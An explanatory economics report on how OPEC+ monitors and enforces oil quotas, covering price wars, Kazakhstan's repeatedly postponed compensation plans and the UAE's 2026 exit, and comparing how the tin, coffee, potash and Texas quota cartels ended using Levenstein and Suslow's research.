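A price war also hurts members that kept to their quotas. The small exporter in the example would lose the same 44 percent even if it had never cheated, and without savings it might suffer more than the country that cheated. This causes resentment. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia pushed through the third large increase despite objections from a group of members led by Russia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Arabia tightens grip on Opec+ by pushing through oil surge* (2025).

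The punisher also cannot end the price war whenever it likes. Unsold oil goes into storage, and Takin and Takin found that the market took more than a year to stabilize after earlier collapses, partly because buyers had to use up those stocks. Foreign governments with their own oil industries may also intervene. Trump pressed Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle in 2020 because very low prices were hurting American producers.

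Price wars are much rarer than cheating, partly because punishing every small breach with one would cost Saudi Arabia far more than the breaches do. Blas counts four Saudi price wars in 35 years.

### Why the others agreed to cut

Exporters returned to negotiations after each price war, which suggests that punishment works. Bob McNally, an oil analyst and former White House official quoted by Gulf News, says that both deliberate "sweatings" between 2014 and 2025 continued until the group was cohesive again. But if punishment were the main reason, the countries that had cheated should have changed the most. Instead, Saudi Arabia itself made the deepest cuts after the price war of 2014–2016. Kuwait and the UAE soon went back to overproducing after 1988, and American shale companies never joined any agreement.

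Oil fell from $147 a barrel in July 2008 to $36 in December without a price war, because demand collapsed in the financial crisis. Between September and December, OPEC agreed to withhold 4.2 million barrels a day, almost exactly as much as it cut in 1998 and 1999. The low price was apparently enough to produce an agreement, even though no producer was being punished for cheating.

Recovering demand can't explain most of these agreements, because exporters usually reached them while the market was still weak. The clearest case is April 2020, when demand was close to its lowest. A recovery can make an agreement easier to keep, because the group can raise its quotas to match what members are already producing. But a recovery also makes extra oil easier to sell. OPEC overproduced heavily in 2004, when demand was growing strongly.

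Low prices therefore seem to be the main reason that exporters agreed to cut output. Saudi Arabia still mattered, because it could often have supported the price by cutting alone, as it did in the early 1980s. When it refused, the others had to choose between a low price and cuts of their own. A price war works more by ending the price support that a swing producer gives everyone than by singling out cheats. This can lead to a new agreement, but members have the same reasons to exceed their quotas once the price recovers.

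In a statistical study, *Testing for the cartel in OPEC*, Almoguera, Douglas and Herrera (2011) found that OPEC switched back and forth between collusion and competition from 1974 to 2004. Collusion raised the price in some periods, but on average the price was no higher than under ordinary (Cournot) competition. If price wars had restored discipline for long, we would expect a higher average.

The threat of a price war may have curbed cheating more than the wars themselves did. *OPEC's crude game* (Gundersen and Hvinden, 2021) models a cartel in which rare but severe price wars interrupt long periods of cooperation, and finds similar patterns in OPEC's output. As in Green and Porter's model, the threat deters cheating during the quiet periods, so a history of price wars probably understates the threat's effect. But OPEC's members overproduced in most of the quiet periods too, so the threat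 may have kept their cheating small but didn't stop it.

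## How does OPEC+ measure output and collect repayment, and why did the UAE leave?

Between price wars, OPEC+ responds to overproduction more mildly. It estimates each member's output every month, and members that have exceeded their quotas submit plans to repay the excess by producing less later. The estimates can reveal a large breach within weeks, but getting the worst offender to repay has been much harder. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), by then only slightly over its quota, left the group.

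### Counting other countries' oil

OPEC members have reason to misreport their output, either overstating it to get a larger quota or understating it to hide overproduction. The OPEC Secretariat therefore averages estimates from trade publications, consultancies and other outside organizations, which it calls secondary sources. For *OPEC Oil Production Data*, Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) interviewed these organizations and found that they all used much the same method. They start with a country's exports, add what it uses at home, and adjust for changes in storage. If a country exports 3 million barrels a day, refines 600,000, burns 200,000 in power stations and puts 100,000 into storage, they would estimate its output at 3.9 million.

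Exports are the easiest part of output to check, because nearly all of OPEC's oil leaves by ship. But a tanker's tracking signal doesn't show how much oil is on board, so analysts usually assume a standard load. Crews also sometimes switch the signal off. By November 2026, Gulf exporters were doing this to get more oil through the Strait of Hormuz, which the Iran war had largely closed, according to Interfax's *ОПЕК+ остался без квот на добычу в 2027 году из-за разногласий* (2026).

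Home use is harder to estimate. Mollet and Al Muhanna estimate that Saudi power stations burned between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels of oil a day, depending on the season, and the official figures came out two months late. Iraq burned up to 200,000 barrels a day and published no figures.

Members can also dispute what counts as crude oil. OPEC excludes condensate, but exporters often blend it into their crude before shipping, and the lightest crudes are hard to tell apart from it. The Astana Times reported that Kazakhstan produced nearly 100 million tons in 2025 including condensate, or roughly 2 million barrels a day, while OPEC counted 1.78 million barrels a day.

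In 2016, the secondary sources' estimates of OPEC's total output in a given month differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, or 4 to 5 percent. Most members exceeded their quotas by no more than that percentage on average from 1986 to 2004, so a country that is 2 or 3 percent over its quota can plausibly blame errors in the estimates. Averaging the estimates reduces the error less than it would if they were independent, because many analysts consult one another before publishing.

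Monitoring is somewhat easier in Nigeria, Algeria and other countries where foreign companies produce oil jointly with the state. The secondary sources claim to have confidential contacts inside those companies.

OPEC+ ministers decide whose estimates of their own countries' output count. In March 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency as relations with it deteriorated over climate policy and energy supplies, according to S&P Global. In February 2025 they dropped the US Energy Information Administration and the consultancy Rystad Energy and added three other firms. A source in the group said the American agency hadn't been providing the information the group needed and denied that the decision was political, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (2025).

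A Joint Ministerial Monitoring Committee reviews the figures every two months and can call extra meetings. OPEC describes the committee's task as reviewing the market, output and compliance, and mentions no power to penalize anyone.

### How long a breach stays hidden

News agencies publish their first estimates around the end of each month, and most of OPEC's sources have theirs ready within another week. OPEC's own report comes next, and its figures for March 2026 were available by April 13, when Interfax published *OPEC+ reduces oil production by 7.6 mln bpd in March* (2026). A large breach therefore takes about two weeks to detect if it happens at the end of March and about six weeks if it happens at the beginning. A small or disputed breach takes longer to establish.

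In the earlier example of five producers, the threat of permanent competition could deter a patient producer from cheating even if detection took three and a half years. A six-week detection delay is therefore far too short to explain why members keep overproducing. The problem is probably how the other members respond once they know about it.

### Repaying in oil

OPEC bases a member's compensation plan on a running total of its monthly excess over quota, measured in barrels a day. If a member exceeds its quota by 100,000 barrels a day for three months, OPEC records a debt of 300,000, which the member can clear by producing 50,000 barrels a day below its quota for six months. In March 2025, seven members owed a combined 4.203 million, according to Argus Media's *Opec overproducers outline new compensation plans* (2025). That total covered 14 months in which the seven together exceeded their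 quotas by an average of 300,000 barrels a day, or about 128 million barrels in all.

Prompt repayment would remove the gain from cheating. Suppose one of the five producers makes 11 units instead of its quota of 9, while the others comply. Its profit rises from 405 to 473. If it makes only 7 units in a later period to repay the excess, it earns 329. Its total for the two periods is 802, slightly less than the 810 it would have earned by complying, and the other four recover exactly what they lost.

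Cheating can become worthwhile if the producer can delay repayment. If a period is a month and the producer values next month's profit at 99 percent of this month's, a delay of a year is enough. If the producer never repays, it keeps the whole gain.

In January 2026, four members submitted new plans to make up for overproduction since January 2024. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) lists how far below their quotas they promised to stay, shown here in thousands of barrels a day.

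| Month | Kazakhstan | Iraq, UAE and Oman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 131 | 136 | 267 |
| January 2026 | 279 | 136 | 415 |
| February | 569 | 139 | 708 |
| March | 569 | 141 | 710 |
| April | 650 | 160 | 810 |
| May | 669 | 162 | 831 |
| June | 669 | 160 | 829 |

Kazakhstan promised to produce only 900,000 barrels a day in June, 669,000 below its quota of 1.569 million. It had produced almost twice as much in November, 1.759 million. Oil cost about $61 a barrel when the plans came out (Gnana, 2026, *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June*). At that price, staying that far below its quota for one month would have cost Kazakhstan about $1.2 billion in sales.

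### Always next year

The steep rise toward June resulted from repeated postponement. Iraq and Kazakhstan submitted compensation plans in late July 2024 but missed that month's targets, which were extra cuts of 70,000 barrels a day for Iraq and 18,000 for Kazakhstan, according to Interfax's *OPEC Secretariat receives updated compensation plans from Iraq and Kazakhstan* (2024). Abdallah and Saba's *OPEC says Iraq and Kazakhstan have updated overproduction compensation plans* reported that the two countries then promised to make up the whole excess by September 2025. By March 2025, the final date had moved to June 2026.

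The table compares seven of the later schedules, again in thousands of barrels a day. The total owed is the running sum, and the middle columns show how much members promised to hold back in each of two months.

| Schedule issued | Total owed | Due in September 2025 | Due in June 2026 | Owed by Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4,203 | 435 | 217 | 908 |
| April 2025 | 4,573 | 520 | 219 | 1,299 |
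| September 2025 | 4,779 | 275 | 829 | about 2,630 |
| October 2025 | 4,679 | 232 | 830 | 2,917 |
| December 2025 | 4,589 | – | 832 | 3,357 |
| January 2026 | 4,570 | – | 829 | 3,536 |
| April 2026 | 3,797 | – | 899 | about 3,000 |

The April and September 2025 figures come from Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers issue new compensation plans* (2025) and *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). The October figures come from Anil's *OPEC secretariat receives updated compensation plans from countries including Russia, Iraq* (2025). The December figures come from Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025) and Interfax-Ukraine's *Four OPEC+ countries must compensate for nearly 4.6 mln bpd*. The last row uses TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production* (2026) and an estimate of Kazakhstan's debt from mosregtoday.ru's *Дефицит, волатильность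 и компенсации*.

Between April and September 2025, Kazakhstan reduced its promised cut for September 2025 from 135,000 barrels a day to 10,000 and raised its promised cut for June 2026 from 36,000 to 650,000, which accounts for the whole increase in the June total. The final date stayed fixed while the debt grew, so the monthly amounts had to increase and became less believable. In April 2025, Kazakhstan needed to repay an average of about 87,000 barrels a day over 15 months. By January 2026, it needed to repay about 505,000 a day over seven months, the first of which had already ended.

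Between April 2025 and January 2026, the other members reduced their combined debt by 2.24 million, or about two-thirds, but Kazakhstan's debt grew by the same amount, so the total was almost unchanged. Saudi Arabia had owed only 15,000 and cleared it by September. Interfax's *OPEC+ countries must compensate 4.57 bpd of excess oil output* (2025) put Russia's debt at 691,000, and Russia was off the list by December. Iraq, long one of the worst overproducers, reduced its debt from 1.934 million to 771,000.

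This overstates how much the members held back, because OPEC+ was raising quotas at the same time. Suppose a country produces 4.1 million barrels a day against a quota of 4 million, adding 100,000 to its debt every month. If the group raises its quota to 4.2 million, the same output repays 100,000 a month, so the country can clear its debt without cutting production.

The last reduction involved even less restraint. Iraq and the UAE seem to have cleared most or all of their remaining debt through production cuts they had to make because they couldn't ship their oil. The schedule published on April 7, 2026 assigned 1.214 million of repayment to March, which was already over. Iraq's share was 417,000 and the UAE's was 178,000, according to ENGINE's *OPEC+ members update compensation plans* (2026), and neither had anything to repay in April. The war had cut Iraq's output to 1.6 million barrels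 a day in March, from 4.2 million in February.

After that, the schedules stopped appearing. The world was short of oil, and the other members no longer asked Kazakhstan for a repayment plan, according to Interfax. OPEC+ ministers still stressed the "critical importance" of the compensation mechanism in June 2026, in a statement printed in Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*.

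### Could Kazakhstan have complied?

Kazakhstan's government has a reasonable excuse for some of the excess. Most of the growth in 2025 came from Tengiz, which a Chevron-led consortium had just expanded. If the government can't tell the consortium to produce less, it has to make the cuts at other fields. To reach 900,000 barrels a day from its November 2025 level, Kazakhstan would have had to cut 859,000 barrels a day, which would have been hard without cutting output at the large foreign-run fields. The energy minister, Yerlan Akkenzhenov, conceded in October 2025 that the country could not yet fully meet its schedule, according to Oilreview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026).

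But the government knew about the expansion when it made its promises. *Opec+ overproducers cast doubt on compensation pledges* (Calik, 2025) reported in April 2025 that Kazakhstan was signaling output of around 1.8 million barrels a day, some 300,000 above its target, while pledging to produce less than the target. A year later, according to The Astana Times, Akkenzhenov told a government meeting that talks were under way with the major producers about increasing output. A government that simply could not restrain foreign companies would have had no reason to hold such talks.

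In December 2025 Kazakhstan produced 1.522 million barrels a day, 47,000 below its quota. A drone attack had damaged the Black Sea terminal that handles most of its exports, and the weather was bad. Even then, the shortfall was only about a third of the repayment due that month. In March 2026 it produced 1.733 million barrels a day, which was 164,000 above its ordinary quota and 783,000 above the level it had promised after compensation.

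The other members punished Kazakhstan mainly by raising their own output in 2025, which did little to change its behavior. They may have kept accepting its revised plans because a full price war would have hurt all of them and expelling Kazakhstan would have freed it from any limit. Plans that left most of the cuts until the end at least let the group present the excess as temporary.

### The UAE leaves

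The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on May 1, 2026. It had once been OPEC's heaviest overproducer, but by the 2020s it complied fairly well. Its overproduction debt in April 2025, added up from monthly figures over 15 months, was 386,000 barrels a day. That averages about 26,000 barrels a day, or less than 1 percent of its output. In February 2026, the last month before the war disrupted its exports, it produced 3.419 million barrels a day against an ordinary quota of 3.411 million.

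The UAE wanted to produce much more than that. It had spent years enlarging its capacity and arguing that its quota was too low, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged* (2026). How far the quota fell below the UAE's capacity depends on which capacity figure we use. By November 2026 it was pumping about 4 million barrels a day, according to Interfax, so its capacity was at least that large. It planned to produce 5 million in 2027, but that doesn't show it already had the capacity to do so.

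If the UAE's capacity was 4 million barrels a day, its quota kept about 15 percent of it idle. Saudi Arabia, which said it could produce 12.3 million without major investment, was leaving about 18 percent idle under its own quota at the time, so on that figure the UAE had no special grievance. With a capacity of 5 million and the same quota, the UAE would have left 32 percent idle. It therefore had a stronger case against the quotas it expected in future than against the one it already had.

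Suhail Mohamed al-Mazrouei, the UAE's energy minister, told Reuters that the decision to leave followed a review of the country's energy strategy and that his government had not discussed it with other countries. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had also fallen out politically, including over Yemen, where they backed rival factions. This rift probably made leaving easier, but the dispute over quotas was older and is enough to explain the decision.

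The war made it a good time for the UAE to leave. Oil had risen above $100 a barrel, so extra supply was unlikely to make the price collapse. The UAE's main export port lies outside the Strait of Hormuz, while Saudi Arabia had to send its exports west by pipeline to the Red Sea, so it could not easily have flooded the market in response.

### Leaving instead of cheating

Leaving a cartel can be as profitable as cheating on it. If one of the five producers makes 11 units while the other four stay at 9, it earns 473, whether it is a member breaking its quota or an outsider with no quota. If the others cut by two units to support the price, it earns 495. An outsider does not have to make up for overproduction with later cuts or hide its output, but it loses its say over the quotas and any loyalty the remaining members might have shown it.

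Which of the two a country chooses probably depends on how much extra it wants to produce, for how long, and whether it has an excuse. A small excess can pass as an error in the estimates. The UAE wanted to permanently raise output by hundreds of thousands of barrels a day. Its state oil company dominates the country's oil industry, so the UAE could hardly have blamed foreign operators as Kazakhstan did.

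Leaving is attractive only while enough others stay. If all five producers could make 11 units and all of them left, each would earn 385, less than the 405 each earns by complying. Rystad analyst Jorge Leon made the same point about oil in The Straits Times' *OPEC+ braces itself for difficult 2027 oil output talks* (2026). He said every barrel that OPEC+ holds back gives the UAE a chance to sell more.

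When a dissatisfied member leaves, its extra oil no longer counts as overproduction in compliance statistics, so the group's record can improve even as its control of the market shrinks. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for. Iraq has warned that it may leave too if its quota doesn't rise.

### New baselines and no new quotas

OPEC+ tried to settle the dispute over quotas by asking outsiders to measure each member's capacity. It defines capacity as the output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, allowing for maintenance, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The American firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members. A non-US firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Members can ask for a new assessment every year.

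An independent assessment makes it harder for members to overstate their capacity but gives them more reason to build it. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in exploration and wells. Ghoddusi and colleagues modeled this incentive. The extra capacity then makes the next quotas harder to keep.

The assessors put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026), while Iraq claims 5.2 million. Its quota in late 2026 was 4.431 million, or about 90 percent of the assessors' figure. If OPEC+ applied the same percentage to Iraq's figure, the quota would rise by about 250,000 barrels a day, worth more than $6 billion a year at $70 a barrel. Kazakhstan, the country furthest above its quota, also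 objected that its assessment was too low. It was in effect asking for a bigger quota, which would shrink its future overproduction without any change in its output.

Ministers endorsed the assessments on November 29, 2026, and gave members with objections until the end of March 2027 to pursue them with the consultants, according to Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026). OPEC+ did not publish results for individual countries, and the ministers deferred the new quotas to June 6, 2027, or earlier if the market allows. The existing quotas were due to expire at the end of 2026. People familiar with the talks had told Reuters that members agreed in principle to extend the existing quotas for three months, but the statements issued on November 29 announced no extension.

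Seven members had been meeting every month to adjust their output. Russian deputy prime minister Alexander Novak said they had also ended that arrangement and left the work to the monitoring committee, which meets every two months. The group may therefore react more slowly to a breach, even if it detects one as quickly as before.

Output in 2026 is poor evidence of whether members would have kept to their quotas. OPEC+ fell 7.5 million barrels a day short of its planned output in March, and the shortfall was still about 3.3 million in October, according to Interfax. Most of the shortfall came from countries that couldn't export their oil or whose facilities were under attack. Compliance with quotas will matter again if Gulf exports recover. Rystad expects the global oil surplus to reach 5 million barrels a day in 2027, and the remaining members would then have to decide who should cut while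 the UAE raises its output.

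## How did other commodity agreements and cartels end?

OPEC has fought price wars and lost members, but it has been assigning quotas for more than 40 years. Few agreements to support a commodity's price have lasted that long. The agreements for tin, coffee and potash each ended differently, and ordinary quota cheating doesn't fully explain any of the three endings.

### Tin

None of the three cartels that tin producers formed between 1929 and 1935 lasted more than three years, according to a table in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review of cartel research. The International Tin Council, which ran a series of agreements from 1956, lasted much longer. Its members included countries that bought tin and countries that mined it. It supported the price with export quotas and a buffer stock, a store of tin whose manager bought when the price neared an agreed floor and sold when it neared an agreed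 ceiling.

Suppose users buy 150 tons of tin a month at the floor price, of which members supply 110 and outsiders 40. If a recession reduces purchases to 140 tons a month for half a year, the manager can buy the extra 60 tons and sell them when demand recovers. But if the outsiders permanently raise their output to 60 tons a month, the manager has to buy 20 tons every month with little hope of selling them. The members can stop this only by cutting their exports to 90 tons, and they have to cut again each time the outsiders produce more.

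The International Tin Council faced a surplus in the early 1980s. Drinks companies were switching from tinplate to aluminum cans, and Brazil, which stayed outside the agreement that began in 1982, opened rich new deposits and more than tripled its output in the first half of the decade. The council's quotas cut members' exports by almost 40 percent, but smugglers took tin out of the Southeast Asian member countries, much of it through Singapore, and sold it outside the quotas.

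The manager kept buying tin. When the members' contributions ran out, he borrowed from banks, with the tin as security, and bought more through brokers for later delivery. His own purchases were holding up the price of tin, so the loans were safe only as long as that price held.

On October 24, 1985, he told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer pay. The council owed banks and brokers almost £900 million. The exchange suspended tin trading until 1989, and the price fell by about half. The member governments refused to cover the debts, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1989 that they didn't have to. The creditors settled the next year for £182.5 million, about a fifth of the total.

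Smuggling was a kind of cheating, though the smugglers were largely evading their own governments. Even without smuggling, members would have had to keep giving up sales to Brazil. The buffer stock supported the tin price much as Saudi Arabia had supported the oil price, but stopping was riskier for the tin council. When Saudi Arabia stopped, it could make up some of the loss by selling more oil, while the council had only loans to repay and a stock of tin that was losing value.

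### Coffee

Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 and its successors, importing countries that joined promised to turn away coffee without proof that it fell within the exporter's quota. Customs officers in countries with no coffee of their own to sell therefore did much of the policing. The United States accepted higher coffee prices partly because it feared that poverty in Latin America would spread communism.

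But the quotas covered only sales to countries inside the agreement. Suppose an exporter harvests 10 million bags of coffee and has a quota of 7 million. It sells those for $120 a bag and the remaining 3 million to non-members for $60. The extra sales bring in $180 million and break no rule. Roasters in member countries pay twice as much as roasters elsewhere, so a dealer can make a large profit by smuggling the cheap coffee into member countries. By the late 1980s, exporters were selling to the Soviet bloc and other non-members at discounts of roughly this size, and importing members were complaining.

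Members of the International Coffee Agreement were complaining about their shares of the quota. Brazil, the largest exporter, had about 30 percent of the total and refused to give up much of it. Drinkers increasingly preferred the milder arabica coffee grown in Central America, and the countries there wanted larger quotas. The United States backed them. The members could not agree, and the quotas lapsed in July 1989. By 1992, the average price of coffee was less than half what it had been in 1988.

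Better monitoring would not have saved the coffee quotas, because everyone knew about the cheap sales to non-members, and the dispute over shares was about what the rules should be. In 1993 a group of exporters began to hold back coffee without the importers' help, but they gave up in 2001. By then Vietnam had become one of the world's largest exporters.

### Potash

Potash is a group of potassium salts used mainly as fertilizer. A few countries have most of the large deposits. Levenstein and Suslow count eight potash cartels, the first of which began in 1877. The cartels lasted between one and 20 years.

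Some of these cartels sold all their members' output through a single office, called a joint sales agency. Levenstein and Suslow consider this the strongest way to monitor a cartel, because a member that doesn't set its own prices can't offer secret discounts. Seven of the 19 industries they studied closely had such an agency, and most of the seven were among the more successful.

From 2005 the Russian company Uralkali and the Belarusian state company Belaruskali exported through a joint agency, the Belarusian Potash Company. In December 2012 the president of Belarus signed a decree ending the agency's exclusive right to export the country's potash. On July 30, 2013, Uralkali stopped using the agency and accused Belaruskali of selling potash outside it. Given the decree, this was not secret cheating of the kind that worried Stigler.

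Uralkali announced that it would produce at full capacity, and its chief executive predicted that the potash price would fall below $300 a ton. The price Chinese buyers paid fell from $400 in early 2013 to $305 in January 2014. Belarus blamed Uralkali for the split and arrested the chief executive in August 2013.

Uralkali's accusation doesn't prove that it left because of outside sales. It had low costs and room to expand, so it might have wanted a larger share of the market anyway. But if the price fell from $400 to $305, it would have had to sell about 31 percent more potash to keep its revenue the same. That makes market share alone a less convincing motive, unless Uralkali thought the arrangement was already failing.

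### Quotas enforced by law in Texas

A state agency set production quotas for Texas oil companies for about four decades. The discovery of the huge East Texas field in 1930 had flooded the market, and some oil sold for around 10 cents a barrel the next year. A landowner owned whatever oil came up through his wells, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land, so each producer had good reason to pump quickly before someone else could take the oil.

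The Texas Railroad Commission set limits, which many producers ignored. In August 1931 the governor sent the National Guard to shut the field, but the federal courts ruled that he had exceeded his powers. In 1932 the legislature gave the commission clear authority to restrict output to what the market would buy. Producers still smuggled oil pumped above the limit, known as "hot oil", to refineries and across state lines. Congress banned interstate shipments of hot oil in 1935.

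Legal enforcement let a state punish one producer at a time. In the earlier example of five producers, a cheater earned 35 by producing a tenth unit, and punishing the cheater with full competition cost each of the five 180 a period. A fine of 40 would remove the gain and cost the other four nothing. If inspectors caught only one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed 140, an amount the state could still collect.

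The law also dealt with outsiders and with disputes over shares, at least inside Texas. A company that discovered a new field there came under the quotas automatically. No producer could leave the system, as the UAE left OPEC, without abandoning its oil. Producers argued about their shares and sometimes sued, but the commission didn't need their agreement to set a quota.

The commission's authority ended at the state border, however. Other oil states set their own limits, and imports grew until the federal government restricted them in 1959. Texas in effect became a swing producer that had to cut its own output to make room for everyone else's. In the early 1960s the commission allowed many wells to run for as few as eight days a month. The quotas ended in 1972, when the commission let wells run at full capacity because demand had caught up with supply.

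Legal backing doesn't guarantee that a cartel will succeed. From 1933 to 1935, the US government let industries write about 700 "codes of fair competition" that exempted them from much of antitrust law. Levenstein and Suslow cite research showing that steel producers learned to cooperate under their code. Pasta makers failed because their costs differed so much that they wanted very different prices. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* (Zhou, 2012) cites Taylor's study of the same period, which found that agreements reduced output more if they included explicit monitoring, quotas and limits on new capacity.

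### How long cartels last

Across the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed in 2006, cartels lasted about five years on average, with sample averages ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Of 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only one year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a smaller number lasted much longer.

The 19 industries with detailed histories had 50 separate cartels. Their median duration was six years, but a few very long-lived cartels, including a diamond cartel that lasted 100 years, raise the average to 14. The average may also be high because researchers tend to choose industries with a long or interesting history of collusion.

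These figures measure how long members kept trying to cooperate, which can be much longer than the time they actually succeeded. Some cartels formally existed for years but had little effect on prices. OPEC's long life is therefore weak evidence that its quotas work.

### Cheating, entry and disagreement

Levenstein and Suslow compared their own case histories with earlier samples by the economists Paul Eckbo and James Griffin and a separate study by Suslow. The table shows what ended the cartels in each study. Some rows don't add up to 100 percent, because Griffin sometimes listed several causes for one cartel and some of the case histories gave none.

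| Sample | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | New competitors or substitutes | War, government action and other outside events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 61% |
| Case histories | 50 | about a third | just over a third | about a quarter |

The earlier samples combine cheating with disagreement over prices and shares, so they don't show how much damage cheating did by itself. In the case histories, which separate the two, disagreement ended about a quarter of the 50 cartels and cheating ended only three. Members cheated in many of the other cartels too, but this didn't break them up. In the American sugar cartel of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, the other members usually ignored a breach or matched it.

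This is the best evidence that cheating matters less than entry or failed bargaining, but it probably understates cheating. Levenstein and Suslow point out that successful cartels leave more records and attract more historians. A cartel that collapsed within weeks because everybody cheated might leave no trace. The categories also overlap. When members tried to bring in a new producer but couldn't agree on its quota, Levenstein and Suslow counted this as a bargaining problem.

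Bargaining problems tend to trouble cartels early, and entry by outsiders tends to trouble them later. Members can get better at bargaining as they learn about one another and improve their rules. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, mostly without success, before they formed a cartel in 1894, and another formed in 1906 lasted 50 years. Entry becomes more likely with time because outsiders need a while to respond to high prices, but they can then gain market share quickly. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the members of the vitamin B6 cartel gave it up in 1994.

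Rapid growth can also undermine cartels. George Symeonidis studied 151 British industries and found that collusion was most common in moderately growing markets. He suggested that growth makes future profits more valuable, which favors restraint, but that very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new competitors.

### A statistical test of compensation and retaliation

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, and most sold chemicals and other industrial goods. The sample excludes OPEC and other state-run cartels, which also pursue political goals.

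Levenstein and Suslow counted 49 cartels that the authorities broke up without a member volunteering to confess. They called the other 32 endings "natural deaths". Six of these were mainly due to cheating and seven to the growth of competitors outside the cartel. In 17, a member applied for amnesty, usually by reporting the cartel in return for a lighter penalty or none. The cause of the remaining two is unknown.

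A cartel can already be failing for ordinary reasons when a member applies for amnesty. The members of a wax cartel failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg in February 2005, and Shell applied for leniency the next month. Even so, more than half of the natural deaths involved an amnesty application, an option that OPEC members don't have.

Levenstein and Suslow used a hazard model to find out which cartels were more likely to end. The hazard is the chance that a cartel ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. The model assumes that each characteristic multiplies the hazard by a fixed number, called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the hazard in every year, and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. If the authorities broke up a cartel, the calculation for natural deaths counted it as surviving until the breakup and left it out after that.

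Two of the characteristics, compensation schemes and retaliation, concern what members do when one of them sells too much. In a compensation scheme, members agree in advance that any member that oversells will compensate the others. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer well above its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from those below theirs. Retaliation is action the other members take against a cheat without its consent, such as cutting prices or refusing to supply it.

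| Characteristic | Share of cartels | Hazard ratio, natural death | Hazard ratio, broken up by authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 33% | 0.14 | – |
| Retaliation | 19% | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Active trade association | 31% | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Markets or customers assigned to members | 80% | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Each additional member | – | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) |

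These differences are large. A hazard ratio of h changes the share of cartels that survive a given period from S to S^h. Suppose 60 percent of cartels would normally avoid a natural death for five years. That share would rise to 93 percent (0.6^0.14) with a compensation scheme and fall to 12 percent (0.6^4.11) with retaliation.

But the estimates are imprecise, because Levenstein and Suslow estimated the effects of seven characteristics at once from only 32 natural deaths. Their reported test statistics imply 95 percent ranges of about 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation and 1.2 to 14 for retaliation. Retaliation might therefore make a breakup 14 times as likely, or only slightly more likely.

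The number of members in a cartel had no detectable effect, although theory predicts that larger groups should find restraint harder. Large cartels often relied on trade associations, which may have offset this disadvantage. Impatience seemed to matter when a member was short of money. If at least one company earned too little to cover its interest payments, the risk of a natural death was about 3.4 times as high.

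General interest rates had no such effect in that sample. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a later study of American cartels, found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high. It covered 247 of the 524 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, but had no information on why each one ended.

### Does retaliation cause breakups?

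Cartels that retaliated were more likely to fall apart, but they may have retaliated because they were already falling apart. Levenstein and Suslow could not test this because they lacked the information to track retaliation from year to year, and recorded only whether a cartel had ever retaliated. A cartel that fought a price war in its second year and lasted another 15 years therefore counts the same as one that fought a price war in its final month.

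Their own interpretation is fairly close to the second explanation. They think cartels that retaliate often suffer from basic disagreements about prices or shares. In a European cartel for insulated heating pipes, a producer called Løgstør refused the terms that ABB, the industry leader, had proposed. Prices in major markets then fell by 20 percent. The quarrel came before the price war, and the price war didn't end the cartel.

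Levenstein and Suslow could account for one kind of existing trouble, a member's difficulty paying its debts. When they did, the hazard ratio for retaliation was still 3.5, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Financial distress therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, but disagreement among members still could.

Also accounting for the largest companies' share of the industry lowered the ratio to 2.47, and it was no longer statistically significant. Data on that share covered only 57 of the cartels, so the drop might be due to the smaller sample.

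The way cartels entered the sample could also create a false link between retaliation and failure. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that retaliation made the authorities less likely to break up a cartel, perhaps because a price war looks like healthy competition. Successful cartels that retaliated may therefore be missing from the data.

Suppose there are 100 cartels that retaliate and 100 that don't, and half of each group fail. All the failures come to light. The authorities also discover 10 of the 50 successful cartels that retaliated and 25 of the 50 that didn't. A researcher who sees only the discovered cartels will find that 83 percent of those that retaliated failed, compared with 67 percent of the others, even though retaliation made no difference. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that antitrust prosecutions don't produce a representative sample, but they can't count the cartels that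 nobody caught.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a cartel that survives for 20 years has more chances to retaliate at least once than one that survives for two. This should make retaliation look safer than it is, so it can't explain the high hazard ratio. But the same bias might exaggerate the benefit of compensation, since long-lived cartels also have more time to set up a compensation scheme.

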